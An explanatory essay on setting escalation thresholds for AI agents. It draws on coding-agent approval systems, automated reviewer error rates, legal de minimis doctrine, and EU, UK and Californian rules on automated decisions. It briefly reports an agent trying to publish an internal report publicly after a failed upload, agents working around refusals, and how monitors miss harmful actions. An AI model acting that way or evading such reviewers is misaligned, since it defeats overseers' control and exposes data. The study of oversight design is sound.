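# Setting thresholds below which AI agents need not escalate decisions to human overseers

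## What an escalation threshold is and why agents need one

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing records, sending messages or making payments. An escalation threshold separates the actions an agent may take on its own from those it must first put to a person. The threshold can be a level of expected harm or a list of action types. The agent escalates an action above the threshold by pausing it and passing the decision to an overseer, a person who can approve, refuse or reverse what the agent does.

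Thresholds like these are much older than AI. Companies let junior staff spend up to a fixed sum without a second signature, and courts and regulators disregard matters they consider *de minimis*, too small for the law to act on. The question of where to set them comes up again with agents because agents take so many actions so quickly. Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and test software on a programmer's computer.

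### From instruction to result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop an agent runs after a person types an instruction. The agent's software sends the instruction to the language model along with a list of tools, such as one for running commands. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. The software carries out each request, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer. One instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls.

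Anthropic's developer documentation gives a small example. A user tells an agent to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file of program code. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the program file and the test file, edits the program, runs the tests again, sees them pass, and reports that it has fixed the bug. The agent took five actions, and the user specified none of them individually. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) treats each such action as an implicit escalation decision, because the agent went ahead instead of asking. On that view, every agent has an escalation threshold, whether or not anyone chose it.

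### Approval requests

When the deployer requires approval, the loop stops after the model requests a tool and before the software runs it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) divides the approval process into four steps: pausing the action, showing the reviewer the context, recording the decision, and resuming accordingly. In Anthropic's system, the approval request includes the tool's name and exact input, such as the command the agent would run. The agent can wait indefinitely for the answer.

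Many people find raw commands hard to judge. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, includes an example from the technology company Tencent, whose coding agent explains commands in plain language. The user sees a dense line of database code alongside an explanation that the agent will make a compressed backup, save it in a named folder and leave the original database unchanged.

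The user can approve the action, change it and then approve it, or refuse it and give a reason. Many systems can also remember an approval, so that the agent takes matching actions later without asking. This changes the threshold itself based on a single case. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so this rule lets an agent do nearly anything.

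When an overseer approves a tool call, the tool runs and its output goes back into the loop. After a refusal, the tool does not run and the model receives a rejection message instead. The task continues, and the agent typically tries another approach, which may lead to the result the overseer refused, or reports that it could not proceed. OpenAI's *Auto-review* addresses such workarounds for refusals by an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. The refusal comes with an instruction not to seek the same outcome by a workaround, and to continue only with a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

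### Why a person cannot review everything

Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting other systems. Codex's default sandbox lets the agent read files, edit within a designated folder and run local commands, but gives it no network access. The other 720 actions had to go outside the sandbox. Requests to do so are often mundane, such as to run a simple script or call a website.

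If a person needs 30 seconds to read and answer each request, the 720 requests take six hours. Reviewing all 10,000 actions would take 83 hours, more than two working weeks. Using the sandbox boundary as a threshold therefore removes 93% of the review work but still leaves enough to fill most of a working day.

OpenAI gave the 720 requests to its automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex continued with a safer approach, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. A person making the same judgments would have approved about a hundred requests for each one refused, which risks approval fatigue, where reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate. OpenAI presents the snapshot as illustrative, and the proportions vary with the task and the sandbox. The seven refusals are also not a count of harmful actions, because the reviewer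 can approve something harmful and does not check what happens inside the sandbox.

Waiting also has drawbacks. An agent that pauses at midnight for an answer at nine loses nine hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a gate with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay does more harm than the action would. For example, an agent that detects a leak of customer data should perhaps close the connection without waiting for an engineer to wake up. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe that an agent that always escalates never reduces the workload it was meant to take over.

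### Misses and false alarms

Any imperfect threshold produces both misses, in which a harmful action proceeds, and false alarms, in which the system stops or escalates a harmless one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt, which would otherwise have been a miss. Blocking the original upload to the internal drive would have been a false alarm.

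Stopping more actions reduces misses but adds false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the rates of both errors for its automated reviewer in two configurations. In one, a first stage decides alone. In the other, a second stage reviews the actions the first stage stopped and allows many of them. The top and bottom rows of the table follow from the definitions.

| Setting | False alarms (share of harmless actions stopped) | Misses (share of harmful actions let through) |
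|---|---|---|
| Stop every action | 100% | 0% |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |
| Stop nothing | 0% | 100% |

Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are harmful and a person spends 30 seconds on each false alarm. With the first stage alone, that person spends about seven hours on roughly 850 false alarms, and on average 0.7 harmful actions get through. With both stages, the person spends 20 minutes on 40 false alarms, and on average 1.7 harmful actions get through. Using both stages saves nearly seven hours but lets through one more harmful action on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the action does, which the error rates don't measure.

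The trade-off between missing dangerous actions and escalating safe ones gets worse on difficult cases. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a language model to help score 125 coding-agent actions for risk from 0 to 100, and escalated every action at or above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 10 escalated 88% of the safe actions, and a threshold of 35 escalated 26%. To catch every dangerous action, the system had to escalate nearly every action. Turan deliberately filled the set with hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and alarming commands that only delete files a programmer can regenerate, and labelled all 125 actions alone, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday traffic. Even in everyday traffic, though, moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. That requires better judgment of individual actions, and using a stronger model improved Turan's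 results only modestly.

Escalating a harmful action prevents harm only if a person then refuses it, which complicates counting misses. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested a rule-based filter and four AI models on 560 actions that should have been blocked. The filter and the models could all answer "review", which sent the action to a human, and one model did so 47 times. The study had no data on human reviewers, so it reports miss rates both with escalated actions counted as caught and with them counted as missed.

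### Small harms and small probabilities

People call a risk negligible when the harm would be small or when a large harm is very unlikely. A threshold has to handle both kinds of risk, which behave differently.

Suppose an agent that books meeting rooms picks the wrong room one time in ten, wasting $50 worth of time, and an agent that clears out old files deletes a customer database one time in a million, costing $5 million. Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, which is $5 per action for both agents. If the threshold is $10 of expected harm, both proceed without asking a human.

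The booking agent's owner will notice the errors within days and can count them. The clearing agent's owner has probably never seen a deletion, so "one in a million" is a guess. If the true figure is one in ten thousand, the expected harm is $500 per action, fifty times the threshold, and a clean record over the first thousand actions would not rule this out. Volume also matters, because at 10,000 actions a day, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per action happens about once every hundred days.

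IMDA therefore assesses likelihood and impact separately. Impact depends on factors such as whether the agent can alter data or only read it, how sensitive the data are, and whether anyone can undo a change. Likelihood depends on how complex the task is, how freely the agent can plan its own steps, and how exposed it is to outside systems. One can change without the other. For example, if the file-clearing agent gets web access, it may read hostile instructions planted by a stranger, which makes losing the database more likely but no more harmful.

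An escalation threshold can combine separate tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent escalate if its probability of success is below a set level, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Because any one test is enough, an agent that is 99.9% sure it will succeed must still ask before deleting a database. The rule also causes false alarms, because sending a trivial e-mail is as irreversible as sending an important one.

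### Asking first and checking afterwards

An agent escalates a decision before it acts. An overseer can also review an action afterward and reverse it if necessary. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from prior approval to later review. At the first level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent asks for approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. At the third, it asks only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the fourth, it does not ask, though someone may audit its actions later.

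Claude Code offers similar choices as ready-made settings, which Anthropic calls permission modes. Manual mode asks before most file edits, commands and network access. Another mode allows edits within the working folder, and the user inspects the changes afterwards. Most interactive sessions now start in a mode where an automated reviewer decides.

When a human reviews decisions later, the agent doesn't have to wait, and the reviewer can check a batch or a sample at a convenient time. Dayos, an enterprise software company that contributed a case study to IMDA's framework, lets its agent resolve about 60% of internal IT tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. A reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly. Dayos considers this safe because it can reverse every such action. That reasoning is convincing for password resets but weaker for access requests. If the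 agent grants access by mistake, the company can withdraw it, but the recipient may already have read the files. Later review can replace prior approval only where someone finds the error before it does its damage and where undoing the action also undoes the harm.

### The steps in setting a threshold

Whoever deploys an agent must first decide whether any harm may go unreviewed, because a threshold only makes sense if some may. They must then list the decisions the agent must always escalate, however small the potential harm. For all other decisions, they need a threshold below which the agent can act without escalating. They can model it on the levels of harm that regulators in other fields treat as negligible, or calculate it by scoring actions and comparing the harm that review would prevent with the resources it would use. The calculation requires a realistic estimate of how much review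 people can do well.

After setting the threshold's level, the deployer sorts actions into tiers, treating all actions in a tier the same way, and decides how far to rely on the agent's own judgment of when to ask. This system must guard against small harms that add up over many actions, and against the temptation, familiar from regulated industries, for a firm to classify its own changes as minor. Finally, the deployer checks the threshold against the agent's past actions and adjusts it where it has proved wrong.

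## Whether any harm may go unreviewed

Any escalation threshold above zero lets some harm happen without a person reviewing the action first. Lawyers have long justified disregarding small harms with the maxim *de minimis non curat lex* ("the law does not concern itself with trifles"). But courts have sometimes refused to apply it, even to a risk of less than one in a billion, and some philosophers argue that a rational decision-maker would not use such a threshold.

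### Trifles in court

Section 2.12 of the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's 1962 template for state criminal law, applies the maxim to crimes. A judge must dismiss a prosecution if the defendant caused so little of the harm the law aims to prevent that a conviction would be disproportionate. The judge must also dismiss a prosecution for conduct that people customarily tolerate, such as a hiker's shortcut across a field whose owner has never objected.

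A federal appeals court gave regulators a similar power in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), a case about air pollution rules. Judge Leventhal wrote that a regulator can probably exempt cases where regulation would achieve little or nothing, unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". The exemption must serve the purpose of the statute. A regulator cannot grant one merely because the costs of regulating exceed the benefits, so a factory that does moderate damage is not exempt just because cleaning up is expensive.

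The D.C. Circuit gave three reasons for exempting trivial risks from regulation in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). Such exemptions save regulators' time for more important matters and spare people pointless burdens. They can also stop a rule from defeating its own purpose, as when a ban on one slightly risky product pushes people toward a riskier one.

In most of these cases, though, somebody examines the matter before deciding it is trivial. A judge who dismisses a petty charge has read it. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* gives the example of a police officer who lets off a driver for going one mile per hour over the speed limit, and that officer has seen the speed. When an agent acts below its threshold, possibly nobody sees what it does. The maxim supports doing nothing about a matter known to be trivial, so a deployer who wants to leave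 actions unexamined also needs some reason to think they are trivial.

### A ban without exceptions

In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. It added a similar clause for dyes in 1960. In 1986 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, even though it had found that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated that users' lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called the risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and claimed an inherent authority to disregard any risk below one in a million.

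Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. The D.C. Circuit accepted the estimates as accurate and agreed that the risks were trivial. By its comparison, eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days carries nine times the risk of the red dye. It still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because Congress had written an automatic rule for cancer, while telling the FDA to weigh a range of factors for every other hazard in dyes. Scientists had proposed to a House committee that regulators be free to allow minute amounts of a carcinogen, and the committee had rejected the idea.

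The judges also considered why a legislature might want a rule this strict. Cancer alarmed the public, and legislators thought people could easily do without a few shades of lipstick. Congress could also change the ban if it turned out to be a mistake. But legislators had apparently overlooked what manufacturers might use instead. A manufacturer who cannot use a carcinogenic dye with a one-in-20-million risk could legally switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way and twice as dangerous, with a risk of one in ten million.

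The clause caused more trouble with pesticides, because it also covered residues that became concentrated in processed food. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that four pesticides already in use were carcinogens, but it kept their approvals because it considered the risk negligible. The Ninth Circuit held this unlawful in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). GAO, the auditing office of Congress, noted that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

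Cross writes in *The Consequences of Consensus*, a 1997 history and critique of the law, that because of the decision potato growers stood to lose the two fungicides that controlled the blight behind the Irish famine. Chemists could by then detect far smaller traces than in 1958, and tests at very high doses had identified many more possible carcinogens, so the same wording banned much more. In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and required "reasonable certainty" of safety instead, but left the ban on carcinogenic dyes in place.

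Courts still applied the maxim after this. In *Ober v. Whitman* (2001), the Ninth Circuit allowed the EPA to exempt minor sources of airborne particles around Phoenix because nothing in the Clean Air Act forbade it. The outcome in each case depended on whether the people who wrote the rule had left room for exceptions.

If a deployer tells an agent always to ask before deleting a file, and the agent deletes an empty one without asking because it judges that no harm could follow, the agent has claimed the authority that the courts denied the FDA. It may well be right about the file, but if empty files deserve an exception, the deployer should write one. The deployer should also expect to revise any absolute rule, since a rule that is little trouble when an agent deletes two files a day may be unworkable when it deletes thousands.

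### What a perfect reasoner would do

These cases settle who may make an exception but not whether thresholds make sense. In *Why De Minimis?*, the legal scholar Adler (2007) argues that an ideal decision-maker would never use a de minimis threshold. He defines the term broadly, as any procedure in which a choice depends on whether the probability of some outcome falls below a low cutoff. By this definition, "reasonable certainty" of safety is a cutoff expressed in words, so Congress added a threshold to a rule that had none.

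Adler imagines an official with unlimited time and computing power who is still uncertain about the future. If the official cares about people's welfare, the best choice is the action with the highest expected welfare. For any possible outcome O, such as a flood, the value of an action A is

P(O given A) × V(A with O) + (1 − P(O given A)) × V(A without O)

where P is a probability and V is the expected welfare in each case. As the flood becomes less likely, it gets less weight in the sum, but at no point does its weight suddenly drop to zero. A threshold introduces exactly that drop. For example, a one-in-two-million chance of losing $5 billion has an expected cost of $2,500. An official who ignores all chances below one in a million would enter it as zero and spend nothing to prevent it.

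Adler thinks thresholds fit no better with moral views on which people have rights that others may not violate, even for a greater good. Suppose someone subjects you, for thrills, to a bomb that has a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding. If it explodes and kills you, that person has wronged you, however unlikely the explosion was. Driving to work also puts others at a small risk, and a defender of thresholds can object that people must be free to do such things. But driving is acceptable because of its benefits, which a rule can take into account directly. A threshold would also excuse a polluter who, for no benefit to anyone's health, released a chemical that kills the few people with a rare mutation.

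The philosophers Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) make a related argument in *Against the De Minimis Principle* about two paints for a playground. The paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that could give cancer to a child with a very rare condition. An official who ignores risks below a threshold may have to rank the paints as equally good, although the paint without the chemical is at least as good in every possible case and better in one. Decision theorists say that this paint dominates the other, and few would defend a rule that violates dominance.

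As its proponents acknowledge, the argument only works against rules that ignore small risks completely, and an escalation threshold need not ignore them. An agent that deletes a file without asking can still make a backup and record what it did. The deployer makes the playground mistake only by leaving out a backup that has no downside because the deletion seemed too minor.

### Whose risk the threshold measures

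Lundgren and Stefánsson have another argument that applies to all thresholds, including those that only give small risks lighter treatment. It starts from the familiar objection that any particular number is arbitrary, because there is no reason to ignore a risk of one in a million but not one very slightly larger. The philosopher Martin Peterson answered that the boundary can be vague, like the boundary of baldness, and still leave many clear cases on either side.

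Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that whether a risk is negligible depends on how many people bear it. A one-in-10,000 risk of death will probably kill nobody among 100 people, but it will kill about 10,000 among 100 million. A sensible threshold must therefore vary with the context, and someone has to decide what the context is.

Suppose a new chemical exposes everyone in a country of 50 million to a one-in-ten-million risk of death. In a town of 10,000 people, the chance that anyone dies is one in 1,000, and the town council might reasonably disregard it. If all 5,000 towns do the same, together they disregard five expected deaths and a more than 99% chance of at least one.

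A regulator could instead apply the threshold to the whole population, but would then have to consider everyone the chemical will ever affect, along with the other chemicals those people may be exposed to by then. Regulators can't do this, and a threshold that required it would not save them any work. If they may choose either approach, they can reach opposite conclusions about the same chemical. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that thresholds have no place in rational decision-making and doubt that they are much use even as rules of thumb.

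That last step seems too strong for agents. A threshold for single actions has the town council's problem, since each action can look negligible while the total does not. But a deployer is better placed than a chemicals regulator to work out the total. The agent's software can count every action of each type, and the deployer can decide in advance how much expected harm to tolerate in a month and set the threshold for single actions accordingly. An ordinary organisation can attempt this calculation, though it still needs estimates of how often actions go wrong, and the result does not cover harm spread over many companies that use the same agent.

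### Improbable and abnormal outcomes

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) argues that even a perfect reasoner may ignore some risks. In one example, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but you can't rule it out. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and the war would kill several billion people, refusing would cause several deaths in expectation. Under standard decision theory, you should then hand over the wallet. If you consider the threat even less likely, the stranger can threaten something worse and the same conclusion follows.

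Smith finds two faults in the natural response, which is to drop every outcome below some probability and calculate with the rest. The first is that the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose drilling into a wall has a one-in-10,000 chance of releasing asbestos, which is equally likely to be blue or brown. With a threshold of one in 15,000, you must take the asbestos into account. But if you list blue and brown asbestos separately, each has a chance of one in 20,000 and you may ignore both, though nothing about the wall has changed. In the same way, a deployer could end up ignoring the risk of data loss by listing every table in a database as a separate possible loss.

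The other fault concerns random processes. Suppose someone puts a bullet in one of a huge number of revolvers, picks a revolver at random, points it at an innocent person and pulls the trigger. With enough revolvers, the chance of death is below any threshold, and below the chance of killing someone on a drive to the pharmacy. Many people would make that drive to get painkillers for a friend's headache, but Smith would not accept the revolver game for the same reward, however many revolvers there were.

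To account for this, he replaces improbability with abnormality, meaning how much special explanation an outcome would need if it occurred. Killing someone on the way to the pharmacy would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, but the loaded revolver coming up would not, because one of the revolvers had to. On Smith's theory you may ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, and you weigh the others by their probabilities as usual. This also deals with the asbestos case, because "blue or brown" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal colour, so if asbestos is normal enough to count, at least one of the colours is too.

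It isn't obvious how to apply this test to an agent. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, the cause could be a malfunction, as with the brakes, or an unlucky random result, as with the revolvers. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, and developers know that some small share of actions will be wrong, so the error looks more like the revolvers. If so, under Smith's theory a deployer could not ignore such errors, however rare.

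The theory also has a gap, which Smith points out himself. Suppose 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any of them fails. Each failure would be abnormal, so a collapse would be too, and the theory may allow you to ignore it. But if each support independently has a 2% chance of failing, the roof has a one-in-three chance of collapsing. An agent's task can have the same structure, with 20 reliable steps that all have to go right.

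Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reply that the playground argument works just as well against abnormality, and that some abnormal risks are cheap to prevent. They also observe that the worst outcomes can be the most abnormal. Extreme levels of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into buildings, are both more abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary levels. This last objection is serious for anyone who oversees agents, because an agent's attack on another company's computers is very abnormal and among the last things an overseer should ignore.

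### Scarce attention

Thinking about a risk takes time and effort. Most of these arguments rest on the opposite assumption, but a more modest defence of thresholds starts from this fact. Ricci, Cox and Baram (1987), in *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment*, treat negligible levels as partly a matter of allocating scarce resources. A regulator who can't examine every hazard does best to skip the smallest, without having to claim they are harmless. The same holds for overseers, who can't read everything an agent does and have less time for dangerous commands the more they spend on trivial ones.

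Adler accepts that this could justify some thresholds. He compares them to the rule that courts award no compensation for trivial injuries, which makes sense if a lawsuit costs more than the compensation would achieve. But he sees no good way to tell which thresholds are justified. Saving effort is not enough to justify a shortcut, since regulators could also save effort by flipping a coin. To find out whether a shortcut is worth the errors it causes, an official would have to compare its results with those of a full analysis, which means doing the analysis the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

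This is a real problem for one-off decisions, but it matters less for decisions that recur thousands of times. A deployer can have experts examine 500 of an agent's file edits in full, see how many a threshold would have wrongly let through, and apply the result to the next 100,000 edits, which spreads the experts' time over all of them. The method works poorly for rare disasters, which a sample of 500 will almost certainly miss, and for new kinds of action that resemble nothing in the sample, so Adler's doubt still applies to both.

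Limited attention justifies leaving some harm unreviewed, but only under certain kinds of threshold. First, sorting the actions must take little effort. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the FDA could hardly claim to be saving effort on the two dyes, because it had needed elaborate animal tests and then a risk assessment to establish that the risk was trivial. A threshold has the same flaw if an expert must estimate the harm of each action, but not if software can apply it at once, for example by checking whether a command only reads files.

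The case for a threshold also weakens as review gets cheaper. If an automated reviewer can check an action for a fraction of a cent, a shortage of human attention doesn't justify leaving that action unchecked, even if it remains a good reason not to escalate it to a person.

Adler doubts that a fixed line would restrain officials who would otherwise bend the rules, because anyone can check whether a car is going 55 miles per hour, but experts can argue endlessly over whether a risk is below one in a million. A deployer who wants a threshold to restrain an agent or a hurried team should therefore base it on something others can verify, such as the amount of a payment, rather than on an estimate of risk.

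The National Academies chapter raises a different concern, that a formal threshold can turn a risk people tolerate for practical reasons into one they officially permit. For example, a company might let an agent issue refunds under $20 because nobody has time to check them. Someone who reads the rule a year later may wrongly think the company decided that mistaken refunds were acceptable. The company can guard against this by recording the reason next to the threshold, so that if it later hires more reviewers, they know to look at the refunds again.

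## Decisions that must reach a person whatever their size

A deployer can't apply a threshold to every decision an agent makes. Under data protection law in the EU, the UK and California, and under the EU's AI Act, some decisions that strongly affect an individual need a person's involvement before they take effect, and others carry a right to human review afterwards. The deployer has to identify these decisions before setting a threshold for the rest, because an estimate of expected harm can easily miss them.

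### A loan of €300

Suppose a lender's agent handles online applications for small loans. The lender would earn €30 on a loan of €300, and one in ten of the agent's refusals is a mistake, so each refusal costs the lender €3 in expected profit. If the agent only has to escalate decisions with an expected cost above €10, it can refuse these loans without asking anyone. But one applicant needs the money to repair the car she drives to work, and she will lose her job if she can't get it, a loss the lender's calculation doesn't include.

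A lender could try to include the harm a refusal does to the applicant, but it rarely knows what the applicant will do without the money. Legislators have mostly avoided such estimates by basing the requirement for human review on the kind of decision and its effect on the person, with no minimum sum.

### Legal and similarly significant effects

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on them, such as ending a welfare benefit, or that "similarly significantly" affect them. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. The article therefore very probably covers the €300 refusal. It is less clear whether it covers a shop's agent refusing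 to let a customer pay for a T-shirt in instalments.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender turned down a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

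The CJEU disagreed, holding that calculating a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. If calculating the score weren't a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, since SCHUFA would not owe her one and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which a company can breach even if no one complains.

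Often an agent recommends and a person decides. If the person nearly always follows the recommendation, a court may treat it as the decision. A recruiting agent that ranks 400 applicants for a manager who reads only the top 20 has in effect rejected 380 people. The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, so applying it within a single company would extend it. But the judges worried that firms would evade the article by calling the score preparatory, and that worry applies in both cases.

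Article 22 makes an exception when automating a significant decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. When relying on a contract or consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. The agent can then refuse the loan without escalating, but someone must be available to reconsider. If the lender refuses 1,000 applications a day and 3% of applicants object, its staff have 30 cases to review instead of 1,000. Some of the people who don't object may have good grounds to.

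### What counts as human involvement

The UK has moved further towards review after the fact. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles. The test for a significant decision has barely changed, but companies may now automate most such decisions if they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026), describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A UK lender could therefore let an agent refuse loans on its own if the agent uses only income and repayment history.

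The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. It doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can settle particular cases by regulation. For the intelligence services, the same section sets a much weaker test, under which a decision falls outside the rules if a human merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An approval button that a clerk presses 700 times a day would pass the weaker test but might well fail the ordinary one.

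California has the most concrete definition of a human decision. In 2025 its privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal information to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Under the rules, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a decision counts as human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A reviewer who sees only the agent's recommendation fails this test, however senior she is, because she has nothing else to analyse. An analyst who studies the whole file also fails if she needs a manager's permission to depart from the recommendation.

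The Californian rules apply to significant decisions, which Loeb & Loeb's *California's ADMT Regulations* (2025) summarises as those determining access to financial, employment, housing, health care or educational opportunities. A business that automates these decisions must notify people beforehand, let them opt out and explain on request how it used the technology. None of these duties applies if a qualified person takes part in every decision, because in the California Privacy Protection Agency's view it is the lack of human involvement that makes the use higher-risk. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025) explains that a business can also avoid some of the duties by offering an appeal to a reviewer with similar knowledge and powers, if the review is substantive and documented.

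The Californian test is a useful specification for deployers outside California too, because each part describes something they can build. The approval screen must show the applicant's file as well as the agent's conclusion, and the refuse button must work without a second signature. The reviewer also needs enough time. Thirty seconds may be enough to judge a simple command, but it is hardly enough to read someone's financial history.

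### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies whole systems by their intended purpose. Its Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services, and a system intended for a listed use is normally high-risk. The list includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness, whatever the amount, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude systems that use business data to assess only companies. An agent that decides on a €2 million business loan can therefore fall outside rules that cover a €300 personal loan.

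Article 6(3) contains the Act's own de minimis exemption. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. To qualify, it must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
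- prepare for an assessment.

An agent that only gives loan applications a reference number and files them could qualify for the exemption, but a system that profiles people never qualifies, however small its role. The CJEU accepted in the SCHUFA case that scoring people for credit is profiling, so a lender's agent that scores applicants can't use it.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system's high-risk classification, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. In California, by contrast, a qualified reviewer takes the decision outside the rules. A deployer also can't avoid the EU classification by splitting the work among several agents and calling each one preparatory, for example by having one collect documents, another calculate a score and a third write the refusal. The guidelines treat the agents as one system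 if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

General-purpose agents can be high-risk too. Under the draft's general chapter, a system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. In the same chapter, the European Commission warns that a company that changes a system's intended purpose can take on the maker's legal obligations. A lender that assigns a general office agent to loan applications might take on those obligations.

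Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not generally require anyone to approve each decision beforehand, but two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Article 14 alone would therefore let the lender's agent refuse a loan without escalating, but the lender must still satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR.

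### What applies in December 2026

| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Fully in force since 5 February 2026, without retroactive effect |
| California, ADMT rules | In effect since January 2026; as adopted, they give businesses already using ADMT until 1 January 2027 to comply |
| AI Act, Articles 6(3) and 14, for uses listed in Annex III | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
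| AI Act, Article 14, for AI in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The EU made the postponements in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The operative text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change the wording of Articles 6(3) and 14. Most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will come under them only if their design later changes significantly. An agent whose developer regularly replaces the underlying model may soon meet that condition.

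Some details are still unsettled. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised its final guidelines by the end of 2026, though they will not be binding. The UK regulator opened a consultation on its own guidance in March. In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. A deployer planning to use that exception should check the current text.

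### Decisions AI companies keep for people

These laws mostly protect the person a decision is about. An agent that switches off the log of its own actions isn't making a decision about any individual, so the data protection rules on automated decisions don't require anyone to approve it. Deployers need their own list of actions like this that require a person's approval. AI companies are an obvious source for such a list because they use agents heavily in their own research.

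*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines how far these companies have delegated AI research to agents. It relies on public sources, chiefly the companies' own voluntary reports. Agents now write most of the research code and do most of the checking. At Anthropic they lead 26% of research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. To "lead" here means to complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise. Decision-making is delegated least. People still set the overall direction, and senior staff and safety committees make the consequential "go/no-go" decisions.

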